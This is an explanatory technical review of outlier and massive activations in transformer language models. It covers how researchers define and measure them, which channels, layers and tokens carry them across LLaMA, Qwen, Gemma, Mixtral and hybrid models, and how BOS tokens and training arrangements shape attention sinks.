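# Outlier activations in large language models: where they occur, what causes them and how far they can be predicted

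## What are outlier activations, and what is a neuron here?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises these lists through a few dozen layers. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next word. Most activations are small and lie in a narrow range, but a few, called outlier activations, are far larger. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. The median magnitude in that layer was 0.2.

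A few outlier activations can ruin an attempt to store a model's activations in fewer bits, or dominate the statistics researchers use to compare internal representations. Papers differ on how large an activation must be to count as an outlier, and they use "neuron" for two different parts of the network, so results that seem to be about the same thing are often about different things.

### One sentence through a transformer

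Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design in which every layer has the same two parts. Before the model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the units the model works with. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through LLaMA2-7B. It has eight tokens, counting each word and each full stop as one. Many models also put a special token in front, a vocabulary entry that marks structure instead of text. This is usually the start-of-text marker, or BOS. LLaMA2 can run with or without BOS, and most of their experiments left it off, so the first token here is "Summer".

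A lookup table supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This vector is the beginning of the token's residual stream, the running record to which every layer adds its output, and each of its 4,096 coordinates is a channel. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers. Each consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both blocks update the stream by the same rule:

new vector = old vector + block(normalised old vector)

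Blocks only add to the values in each channel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that a very large number added by one block therefore stays in its channel until a later block adds a number of similar size and opposite sign.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update "cold", a head compares the query of "cold" with the keys of all tokens up to and including "cold". A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head then outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares. Because no token can draw on later tokens, "Summer" is available to every token in the sentence, while the final full stop is available only to itself. Because the shares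 must add up to one, a head must distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is useful. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although its content is of little use.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the 4,096 channels into a larger set of hidden units, typically three or four times as many, and then reduces the result to 4,096 channels again. In LLaMA-type models, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the incoming channels, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU (close to zero for very negative inputs, close to the input itself for large positive ones) and multiplies the two. Because both sums grow with the input, their product can become very large. This product determines how much of the unit's fixed output vector is added to the residual stream.

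Before the stream enters either block, RMS normalisation divides each entry of the token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), where d is the number of channels. A learned gain then rescales each channel. Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean. With either method, the input to each block depends on the vector's proportions, not its overall size.

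After the second layer, the residual stream contains 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers for the example's eight tokens. Up to four of these numbers are enormous. They are in channels 1415 and 2533, at "Summer" and the first full stop but not the second.

### Channels and feed-forward neurons

In the looser usage, a neuron is a channel of the residual stream. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) describes "outlier neurons" in BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformers that encode text instead of continuing it. The paper reports that in BERT-base, channel 557 contains the smallest entry of 96.6% of all token vectors. In the stricter usage, a neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes one such unit in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, whose activation distinguishes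 Commonwealth from American English.

A feed-forward neuron belongs to one layer, has its own incoming and outgoing weights, and applies a nonlinear function to its input. A channel, by contrast, runs through the whole depth of the network. Every block reads from it and writes to it, but the channel itself computes nothing. The number of an outlier channel is arbitrary and depends on the training run. When Luo and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa model, the outlier appeared in channel 81, whereas the published model has its outliers in channels 77 and 588.

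This difference is also why outliers in channels are surprising. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) start from the observation that blocks read and write the stream through matrices that mix all the channels. One could therefore rotate the whole stream into new coordinates, rotate the matrices to match, and have the same function with entirely different channel values, so there is no obvious reason for any single channel to be special. (Layer normalisation slightly breaks this symmetry, but the outliers remained when they tested a version unaffected by rotation.) Feed-forward neurons cannot be rotated in this way, because each applies its nonlinear function to its own value alone. A strong signal pointing in a random direction should put roughly 1/√d of its size in each of the d channels. For LLaMA2-7B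 that is 1/64, so a signal of size 2,600 would show up as values of about 40 all over the vector, but nearly all of it is in one or two channels.

In this literature, "outlier neuron" almost always means an outlier channel or a channel that holds massive activations. Feed-forward neurons are part of the mechanism that produces the large values.

### A few tokens, or nearly all of them

Channels can be extreme in two ways. The first is a massive activation, a single extreme value in one channel on one token. The channel has ordinary values on most tokens, but on "Summer" or the first full stop its value is thousands of times the median. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list five regularities: massive activations appear only in the middle layers, only in a few channels and only on a few tokens; the affected channels spike together; and the ratios between their values stay almost fixed. The same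 researchers call the affected tokens spike tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term. It defines massive activations by where they occur, in a few channels of the first token or of other tokens with little meaning, and doesn't specify a size.

An outlier channel, by contrast, is large on most tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports an extreme case in XLNet, another model from the BERT period. In its final layer, channel 667 averages 180 over Wikipedia text, while the other channels average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

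Massive activations and outlier channels can look alike in a plot of maximum values, so Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether they occur in the same channels. Using a definition from earlier work on compression, they found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of the 35 had massive activations, which is good evidence for treating the two as separate categories, at least in these two models.

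Papers use different names for the two kinds of outlier. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) tabulates them: "outlier feature" and "massive activation"; "normal outlier" and "massive outlier"; "channel-wise outlier" and "token-wise outlier"; "outlier" and "activation spike". One paper in the table uses "outlier" for both kinds.

### How researchers came across them

The history explains some of the confusion, since each group came across outliers while studying something else. Luo and colleagues were studying the geometry of word vectors in 2020. The next year Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, were testing how many weights can be deleted from a model. They identified two of BERT-base's 768 channels by their unusual normalisation weights. Zeroing the 48 weights in those channels nearly doubled the model's loss, from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48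 random weights raised it to 2.31. A few months later Timkey and van Schijndel showed that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. (*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits them with the first sighting in GPT-2, though Kovaleva and colleagues had already described a similar effect in the weights behind GPT-2's layer outputs.) All of these models were small by later standards. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied outliers in models with billions of parameters because the outliers were ruining their attempts at quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits. At 6.7 billion parameters they counted about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels. In 2024 Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguished the much rarer and much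 larger values that occur on a few tokens, and named them massive activations.

### Where to draw the line

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state, taken over all channels and all tokens at that layer. They describe this definition as loose. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same idea without numerical thresholds, requiring a value to be large in absolute terms and rare relative to its surroundings.

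In LLaMA2-7B, the five largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median is 0.2. The first four clearly meet both thresholds. The fifth is above 100 but only about 785 times the median, and it is unclear whether that counts as "about 1,000". The median could also be as low as 0.15 before rounding, which would raise the ratio to 1,046. The paper counts at most four. LLaMA2-13B has no borderline case, because the next magnitude after 781 is 51.

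Quantisation work uses a much lower threshold. Dettmers and colleagues treat a value as an outlier if its magnitude is at least 6.0. They set this threshold empirically, after finding that handling every channel containing a value that large in higher precision almost eliminated the damage from compression. For their analysis, they also required the large values to recur in the same channel in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of token positions. They tuned these percentages so that exactly one channel would qualify in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Under this definition, no model with up to 13 billion parameters had more than seven outlier channels.

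The extra conditions exclude many channels. Elhage and colleagues kept the threshold of 6 but dropped the conditions, counting every channel that exceeded it at least once in a test batch of 131,072 tokens. They found 20 to 60 such channels in a typical layer of a model with only 200 million parameters. The 6% rule also depends on the length of the text. Two spike tokens are 0.05% of the positions in a 4,096-token passage, so their channels fail the test, but the same channels would pass in the eight-token sentence about summer and winter, where two tokens are 25% of positions. Values of 6 are also not equivalent when they are measured at different places in the model. Dettmers and colleagues looked mainly at the numbers that enter the attention and feed-forward blocks, which in most current models have already been normalised, while Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the residual stream before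 normalisation.

Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure with no threshold to tune, and chose kurtosis. For one token's vector with entries x₁ to x_d it is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square:

kurtosis = ((x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴)/d) / ((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)²

Fourth powers grow quickly, so a few large entries dominate the numerator. Entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) give a value of about 3. Any vector whose signals point in random directions should also give about 3, for the reason given above.

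Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries, one equal to 100 and the other 999 equal to plus or minus 1. The fourth powers sum to 100,000,000 + 999, so their mean is about 100,001. The squares sum to 10,000 + 999, so their mean is 10.999, and the square of that is about 121. The kurtosis is 100,001/121, or about 827. Without the large entry it would be exactly 1. A random rotation would keep the vector's length the same but spread the 100 across all the entries, leaving them around 3.3 in size, and the kurtosis would fall to about 3. Elhage and colleagues did this with real activations and got a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

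Normalisation divides the same vector by its root mean square, which is √10.999, or about 3.3, and comes almost entirely from one entry. The large entry becomes about 30 and the rest become about 0.3. In a real model the ratio between them is far larger, and Sun, Chen and colleagues observe that normalisation pushes the ordinary entries of a spike token practically to zero.

The entry of 100 is many times the quantisation threshold, so it counts as an outlier by that definition. The vector's kurtosis is also close to the maximum, which is 1,000 for a vector of 1,000 entries. However, the entry is not a massive activation, because it is only 100 times the median and does not exceed 100.

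Kurtosis can also miss massive activations. Elhage and colleagues compute it for each token and average over many tokens. This works well for outlier channels, which raise the kurtosis of every token, but poorly for massive activations, which appear on only a few. In a text of 4,096 tokens, if one token has the highest kurtosis that 4,096 channels allow and every other token has a kurtosis of 3, the average is about 4. Massive activations on the first token would therefore barely change the average, however large they were.

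### Large compared with what?

All of these definitions compare values with a baseline. The 2024 criterion uses the median of the layer, and kurtosis uses a Gaussian distribution. One could also compare a value with the usual value of its own channel. By that standard, a value of 180 in XLNet's channel 667 is ordinary, and a value of zero would be an outlier.

The Gaussian baseline is open to dispute. In curve-fitting on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of openly documented research models, the best match for the activations was usually the logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. A good part of the GPT-2 data fit a distribution with even heavier tails. There were also small separate humps on both sides of the main one, so some values that had looked like strays belonged to small groups. Before this work, a 2023 description had called activations nearly Gaussian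 with outliers. Histograms of the residual stream in the GPT-2 models do look roughly bell-shaped with a few extreme values far out, as would be expected if each value were a sum of many small, independent contributions, but others replied that the tails in the same plots fell off too slowly for a Gaussian. *Basic facts about language models during training*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, found that the distribution starts out close to Gaussian and quickly becomes logistic during training.

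Whether a moderate outlier is surprising depends heavily on the choice of baseline distribution. A Gaussian produces a value more than six standard deviations from its mean about once in 500 million draws, and a logistic distribution does so about once in 27,000. The example sentence has 32,768 values at a single layer, so one such value would be unsurprising if the bulk is logistic but would need explaining if it is Gaussian. Some of the values that a fixed threshold flags may therefore just belong to the ordinary tail of a non-Gaussian distribution.

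Massive activations are too large to be explained by a logistic distribution, under which a value 1,000 times the median magnitude has a probability of about one in 10⁴⁷⁷. Conjecture likewise judged the outliers in the residual stream too extreme to be draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. But size alone does not quite rule out such a distribution. The heaviest-tailed of the later fits, t-distributions with about two degrees of freedom, would produce a value that large about once in 670,000 draws, or about 25 times per layer in a text of 4,096 tokens. However, the large values in LLaMA2-7B recur in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Independent draws from a bell curve of any shape would not explain this pattern, because they would scatter across all channels and tokens.

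The curve-fitting work reported seeing no isolated extreme values in GPT-2, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models with massive activations on the starting token. Both may be right, because a pooled histogram doesn't record which token and channel each value came from, and a sample with few starting tokens would contain few massive activations.

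## Do the same extreme values recur across models?

The four extreme values in LLaMA2-7B could have been an accident of one training run, so Sun, Chen and colleagues examined 25 models from eight families. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, to LLaMA3-70B, with 80. To locate the extreme values, they ran 100 passages of 4,096 tokens through the models and recorded the residual stream after every layer.

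The pattern recurred across models, though the numbers differed. In LLaMA2-13B the largest value was 1,264, compared with a median magnitude of 0.4. In Mixtral-8x7B it was 7,100, compared with 0.3, a ratio of about 24,000, and LLaMA2-70B had values above 15,000. The large values were always in very few channels, such as 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B or 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral. They also tended to appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they first appeared after layer 2 and then stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They emerged at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B.

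The same researchers also found massive activations in two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The activations again appeared in fixed channels, but they were on different patches from one image to the next and only in the later layers. A third vision model, MAE, had no massive activations, but one of its channels, 927, was large on every token, which makes it an outlier channel in the sense used above.

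### Newer models, and the exceptions

The 2024 survey left out BOS by default, although most models normally receive it. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the same numerical criterion to 18 models, each run with and without BOS. With BOS, every model except the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B had massive activations. An earlier OLMo model of about the same size does have them, so neither the developer nor the size explains their absence in OLMo-2-7B.

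BOS mattered most in Gemma, Google's family of open models. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models showed massive activations with BOS and none without it. The Gemma-3 models showed them either way, but the activations were much smaller without BOS. These comparisons rest on plots for the single sentence about summer and winter, so they are weaker evidence of absence than tests on many passages would be.

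Owen and colleagues also found exceptions to the long plateau. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, the values keep rising with depth. The researchers suspect this is because these models normalise the output of each block as well as its input. In Falcon-2-11B, the values climb in several separate steps in the intermediate layers, and in Gemma-7B they jump at the last layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured what each attention and feed-forward block adds to the residual stream in Llama and Qwen models. In all seven models they list, one or two early blocks add the extreme values, and one to four late blocks cancel them. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected channels. "Middle layers" is therefore a fairly exact description of where the extreme values are present, at least for these seven models.

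The table combines the three surveys. The sizes for LLaMA2 and Mixtral come from Sun, Chen and colleagues. The exit layers and all the Qwen rows come from Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The last two rows come from Owen and colleagues. A dash means the source gives no number.

| Model | Largest value | Channels | Enters at layer | Leaves at layer | Tokens known to carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
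| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1415, 2533 | 2 | 31 of 32 | first token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 2100, 4743 | 4 | 39–40 of 40 | first token |
| LLaMA2-70B | over 15,000 | – | 9 | – | first token, punctuation, some short words and numbers |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 788, 1384, 4062 | – | 32 of 32 | first token |
| Mistral-7B | – | 2070 | 2 | – | first token, punctuation, some short words |
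| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 2070, 3398 | – | – | first token, punctuation, "and", "of" |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | 4–5 | 27–28 of 28 | first token |
| Qwen2.5 14B | – | – | 5 | 45–48 of 48 | first token |
| Qwen3 8B | – | – | 7 | 35–36 of 36 | first token |
| Qwen3 14B | – | – | 7 | 40 of 40 | first token |
| Gemma-3 family | above about 65,500 | – | rises with depth | – | first token, punctuation, some ordinary words |
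| OLMo-2-7B | none found | none | none | none | none |

The Gemma-3 figure is a lower bound. Gemma-3's activations exceed the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in 32-bit precision.

### What stays the same and what changes

Within a model, the extreme values barely depend on the text. Over the 100 passages, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B the deviation was about 1%. Ordinary activations vary far more relative to their mean. The activation at the top 1% by size in LLaMA2-7B averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Further training for conversation also hardly changes the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at nearly the same positions and sizes in the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral. The one exception was the chat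 version of Mixtral, where they disappeared from line breaks.

The channel numbers and signs of the extreme values look arbitrary across models. LLaMA2-7B has one large positive value and one large negative value, while LLaMA2-13B has two large negative values. This is to be expected, because renumbering the channels of a model with RMS normalisation, or flipping the sign of one channel everywhere, doesn't change the function the model computes as long as the weights are adjusted to match. The architecture therefore doesn't favour channel 1415 over channel 1416, so which channel has the extreme value must depend on the random starting weights and the course of training.

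When two models have extreme values in the same channel, they are probably related. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have them in channel 2070. If two unrelated models had 4,096 channels each, with extreme values in two of them, they would share one of those two by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sun, Chen and colleagues took the match as a hint that Mixtral began as a copy of Mistral-7B and was then trained further.

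The size of the extreme values varies just as much. It does not grow steadily with the number of parameters, since LLaMA2-13B has smaller values than LLaMA2-7B, and LLaMA2-70B has far larger ones than either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that the training recipe alone can change it greatly. They trained a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and its largest activation was 3,818. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the maximum was 12,275. With weight decay but twice as much training text, it was 1,848. Among these three models, a smaller maximum went with better text prediction.

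Normalisation helps to explain why the size can vary so much. If one entry dominates a vector of 4,096 channels, RMS normalisation turns it into almost exactly 64, the square root of 4,096, and leaves the other entries near zero. The result is nearly the same whether the entry started at 2,000 or at 12,000, so once a massive activation is large enough to dominate, further growth makes almost no difference to the next block.

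### Why published sizes disagree

Some differences between reported values are minor. For LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues give about 2,000 for a plotted example, 2,622 for one hidden state and 2,557 as an average over passages. In models such as Gemma-3, where the values rise with depth, the choice of layer matters more.

Other disagreements are too large to explain this way. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report a maximum of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached in its middle layers, but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B, reached in its final layers. Taken literally, the second figure means that Llama-3-8B has no massive activations, which contradicts the results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. They located the model's spikes in three channels and found that nearly every token in its vocabulary produces one when it comes first.

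The likely explanation is that the two measurements covered different tokens. Li and Subramani were studying how models represent words and their grammatical endings. They fed in whole sentences but recorded activations only at selected nouns, verbs and adjectives, using the last piece of any word the tokeniser had split. They therefore recorded nothing at full stops or BOS. They do not report whether BOS came before the sentences, but by default the Llama 3 tokeniser adds it and the Qwen2.5 tokeniser does not. If they kept the defaults, the first token in Llama-3-8B was BOS, and its extreme values went unrecorded, while the first token in Qwen2.5-1.5B was an actual word and was recorded whenever it was among those selected.

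Repeating the Llama measurement without BOS would test this inference. Until then, the figure of 30 to 40 is best read as the maximum at the selected words, not across the whole model.

Li and Subramani give the same range, 30 to 40, for OLMo-2-7B. This low figure probably holds for the whole model, because Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it even with BOS. A range of 30 to 40 can therefore come from a model without massive activations or from one whose massive activations occur on tokens nobody measured. Comparing sizes across models requires at least the token positions and the BOS setting for each figure.

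### Models that mix two kinds of attention

The models discussed so far use full attention in every layer, so each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it replaces the direct comparisons between tokens with a fixed-size memory that the layer updates at each token, but it retrieves details less well. Hybrid models, such as the recent Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, place a full-attention layer after every few linear-attention layers.

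In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a different profile across the layers of these hybrids. Massive activations peak immediately before each full-attention layer and fall again after it.

To measure this, they found the token that received the most attention in each text, averaged over all the full-attention layers, and followed the largest activation on that token from layer to layer. Taking the largest activation in each layer would have mixed up several tokens, because the token with the largest activation changes more often in hybrids than in ordinary transformers.

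They tested five linear-attention designs at two sizes, 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 500 texts that included prose, mathematics, code and several languages. With one full-attention layer in every twelve, the peak within each run of linear layers fell on the last layer before full attention in 99.4% to 100% of cases, compared with about 9% expected by chance. This measure records only where the peak falls, so a value that rose steadily through the whole network would also give 100%.

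Su and colleagues also measured how much of the activation remained in the layers between two peaks, as a percentage of the lower peak, capped at 100%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models with one full-attention layer in twelve, this retention averaged between 7% and 27%, depending on the design, so the values fall between peaks rather than rising steadily.

Retention rose as the share of full-attention layers increased. In the larger model built on Gated DeltaNet, the linear design that Qwen3.5 uses, it went from 18.4% with one full-attention layer in twelve to 26.6% with one in six and 77.8% with one in three. It rose in all five designs at both sizes. The separate spikes thus join into plateaus, and with full attention in every layer they become the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. Part of the increase may come from the shorter gaps between peaks, which give a value fewer layers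 in which to fade. The retention score covers one layer between neighbouring peaks when one layer in three uses full attention, and ten when one in twelve does.

The most convincing evidence comes from models that Su and colleagues trained themselves. They built versions of a 24-layer hybrid that differed only in whether the single full-attention layer came early, in the middle or late, and the spike moved with that layer. In the version with full attention at layer 12, the spike was already visible after one billion training tokens. The position of the massive activations therefore appears to depend on where the full-attention layers are. This changes how one should interpret the regularity about middle layers, because every layer of an ordinary transformer uses full attention.

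The spikes also matter to the hybrids that have them. Setting the four largest values to zero at the input to each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy on downstream tasks by 21.9% to 63.6% relative to normal operation. The size of the spikes is again adjustable. Adding a gate that scales the output of the full-attention layers made them much smaller but left them in the same places. Removing the gates from the linear layers made them only moderately larger.

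Su and colleagues then examined 12 published hybrids with between 1.2 billion and 397 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. The spikes and plateaus again followed the placement of full attention, even in Nemotron-H, where the spacing is partly irregular. Within Qwen3.5, the size of the activations did not rise or fall consistently with model size. The evidence is more limited than for the small models because much of it consists of traces for representative texts.

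Every model in these surveys has published weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, keep the weights of their main commercial models private. Outside researchers who can only send text to these models and read the replies cannot measure the residual stream, so they cannot check whether the models have massive activations or in which layers. It is reasonable to guess that many closed models have them, because most open models do, but OLMo-2-7B is a working language model without them.

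### Do individual neurons recur as well?

Models can share a pattern even if their individual parts don't match one by one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual feed-forward neurons match across five versions of GPT-2 medium. The models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. This is about the smallest possible difference between two training runs, so the result should be close to a best case for matching.

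They ran 100 million tokens through all five models. For each of the 98,304 neurons in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with its own. The search covered every layer, so a neuron could match one with a different number or at a different depth. They averaged the four best correlations and subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. The difference is the excess correlation. A high value means that the individual neuron has a counterpart, rather than that the layer merely contains similar information.

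Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3% of the total, had an excess correlation above 0.5, although the paper also gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the 0.5 threshold. The neurons above it usually responded to a recognisable feature, such as a comma in the previous token or medical text. Their best matches in the other models also tended to be at a similar depth.

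Most feed-forward neurons have no close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its random seed, while massive activations recur in models with different designs, sizes and training data. These findings are compatible because the test for matching neurons is much stricter. Two neurons match only if they respond alike across millions of varied tokens, whereas massive activations recur if each model has a few channels, not necessarily the same ones, that become extreme on a few tokens.

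Correlation would also be a poor way to match the channels that hold massive activations. Suppose a channel in each of two models has the value 2,000 on the first token of every 4,096-token passage and small, unrelated values everywhere else. The correlation between the two channels would be above 0.999 because of the first token alone. The baseline would also be high, because random mixtures that include such a channel have large values on the first token too, so the excess correlation would be small. We could not tell from either the correlation or the excess correlation whether the two channels are related on other tokens.

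## Which tokens carry the extreme values, and does their meaning matter?

Massive activations occur in different channels in different models, but on much the same tokens: the first token, punctuation and some words with little meaning. In most of the models tested so far, almost any word acquires extreme values when it comes first, so a lack of meaning doesn't explain the first token's values. Papers often describe all these tokens as meaningless, which suggests that they get extreme values because they lack content. That explanation fits punctuation and words with little meaning better than it fits the first token.

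### The types of token

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted language models into three groups by which tokens carry massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does. In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first full stop or line break does too. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, massive activations also appear on other punctuation, such as commas, and on words such as "and", "from" and "of". In passages of 4,096 tokens, Mixtral's tokens with massive activations are mostly near the beginning.

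Tokens of these types don't always have a spike. For example, the second full stop in the sentence about summer and winter has none. If a text contains no full stop or line break, LLaMA2-7B has two massive activations instead of four, both on the first token. LLaMA2-70B has massive activations on digits such as "0" and "2", but only in some contexts, such as dates and years. In a copyright notice dated 2024, they were on the first word and on a "2", and both tokens received a lot of attention.

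Special tokens can also carry extreme values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues put BOS in front of the text, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B stayed in the same locations, except that the first token was now BOS. In Mixtral, only some of them moved to BOS. GPT-2 uses a single token to mark both the start and the end of a text. When this token comes first in GPT-2-XL, its residual vector grows far more steeply than the others in the early layers, then levels off and shrinks towards the last layers. Padding tokens, which fill up a short text to a fixed length, follow a similar pattern. These measurements of the whole vector's length do not show which channels are responsible.

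BERT adds a classification marker at the beginning of the input and a separator after each segment of text. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that heads in the early layers often attend to the classification marker, heads in the middle layers to the separator, and heads in the deep layers to full stops and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. This makes them attention sinks, but it does not show that they carry massive activations. The best-known outliers in BERT are outlier channels.

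Some papers define sink tokens or massive activations partly by a lack of meaning, so the finding that such tokens are uninformative is partly true by definition. Su, Zhang and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it both receives disproportionate attention and carries little information. *Massive Activation Gating Channel* also makes having little meaning part of its definition of massive activations. A proper test of whether meaning matters has to vary the token while keeping its position fixed.

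### Almost any word in first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models by putting the entries of each model's vocabulary in first position and counting how many became spike tokens.

| Model | Vocabulary entries | Spike in first position | Do not spike | Share that spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 113 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 111 | 99.65% |
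| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 300 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 2,477 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 2,419 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 106 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 112 | 99.93% |

(The shares are the published ones. The counts for the two Qwen2.5 models work out at 98.37% and 98.41%.)

A vocabulary of this size includes names, verbs, digits, pieces of program code and characters from many scripts, with no shared meaning. The same entries rarely spike at later positions, although the paper gives no count for this. In these seven models, almost any token spikes when it comes first, so its content hardly matters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say this happens because the first token can attend only to itself.

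For punctuation, the token's identity clearly matters as well as its position, because a full stop can spike in the middle of a text where a noun would not. The same researchers report that full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them. This puts them in nearly the same situation as a first token, which can attend only to itself. If that is right, the spike tokens share a pattern of attention, and a lack of meaning is at most an indirect cause.

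The result also may not extend to every model, since all seven models tested are from the Llama and Qwen families. Gemma-7B and the Gemma-2 models have massive activations only with BOS, so they would presumably do badly on the vocabulary test. The difference plausibly comes from how developers arrange the training text.

### When BOS always comes first in training

Developers usually join training documents end to end, with a marker between documents, and cut the result into windows of fixed length. Most markers therefore fall partway through a window, and a window can begin at any point in a document.

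Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) varied this arrangement in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. They trained LLaMA2-style models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in windows of 2,048 tokens. In some models each token could attend to everything before it in the window, including earlier documents, while in others it could attend only to its own document. For each design, they also trained a version in which every window began with BOS and all later tokens could attend to it.

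They then tested the models with and without BOS on 100 validation texts of between 512 and 2,048 tokens. Their sink score is the percentage of attention heads that give the first position at least 30% of their attention on average. A lower loss means the model predicts the next token better.

| Tokens can attend to | BOS in training | Test input | Sink score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole window | none, only an end marker | marker + text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
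| whole window | none, only an end marker | text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| whole window | always first | BOS + text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| whole window | always first | text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| own document | none, only an end marker | text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| own document | before each document | BOS + text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| own document | before each document | text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| own document and BOS | always first | BOS + text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
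| own document and BOS | always first | text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

If BOS always came first in training, removing it at test time eliminates the sink and makes the model's predictions far worse. The loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56, which means that the probability the model typically gives the correct next token falls from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1,900.

Models trained without BOS form a sink on whatever token comes first. Barbero and colleagues call this sink slightly weaker, which is a fair description when the score is 65%, compared with 91% for training with BOS. The description fits less well for models whose tokens attend only to their own document, where the score without BOS in training is 28%. The losses in all the undisturbed cases lie between 2.67 and 2.70, so models with weaker sinks did not predict noticeably worse.

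The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether meaning matters. The end marker has no content, while the first word of a text usually has some. Yet the score is practically the same whether the marker or an ordinary token comes first, so in that model the marker's lack of content gave it no advantage.

The model trained with BOS before each document, but not always at the start of the window, also performed well without it. Its sink score fell from 83% to 50%, but its loss rose by only 0.01. Many of its training windows probably began in the middle of a document, with an ordinary word in first position. The collapse of the models trained with BOS always at the start looks like a failure on a kind of input that never occurred in their training.

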